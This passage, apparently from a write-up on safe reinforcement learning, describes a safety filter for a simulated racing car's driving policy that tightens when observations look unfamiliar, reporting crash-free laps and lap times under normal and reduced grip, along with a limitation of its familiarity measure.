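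A third filter became stricter when the driving policy's observations looked unfamiliar, much as CAP adapts its penalty weight to real costs. With this filter, the car never crashed, and it averaged 30.2 seconds per lap with normal grip and 30.8 with less. The filter's measure of familiarity couldn't detect the loss of grip, but the filter still worked because the sharp corners, where grip mattered most, also looked unfamiliar. It probably wouldn't have become stricter on a familiar corner that had become slippery.
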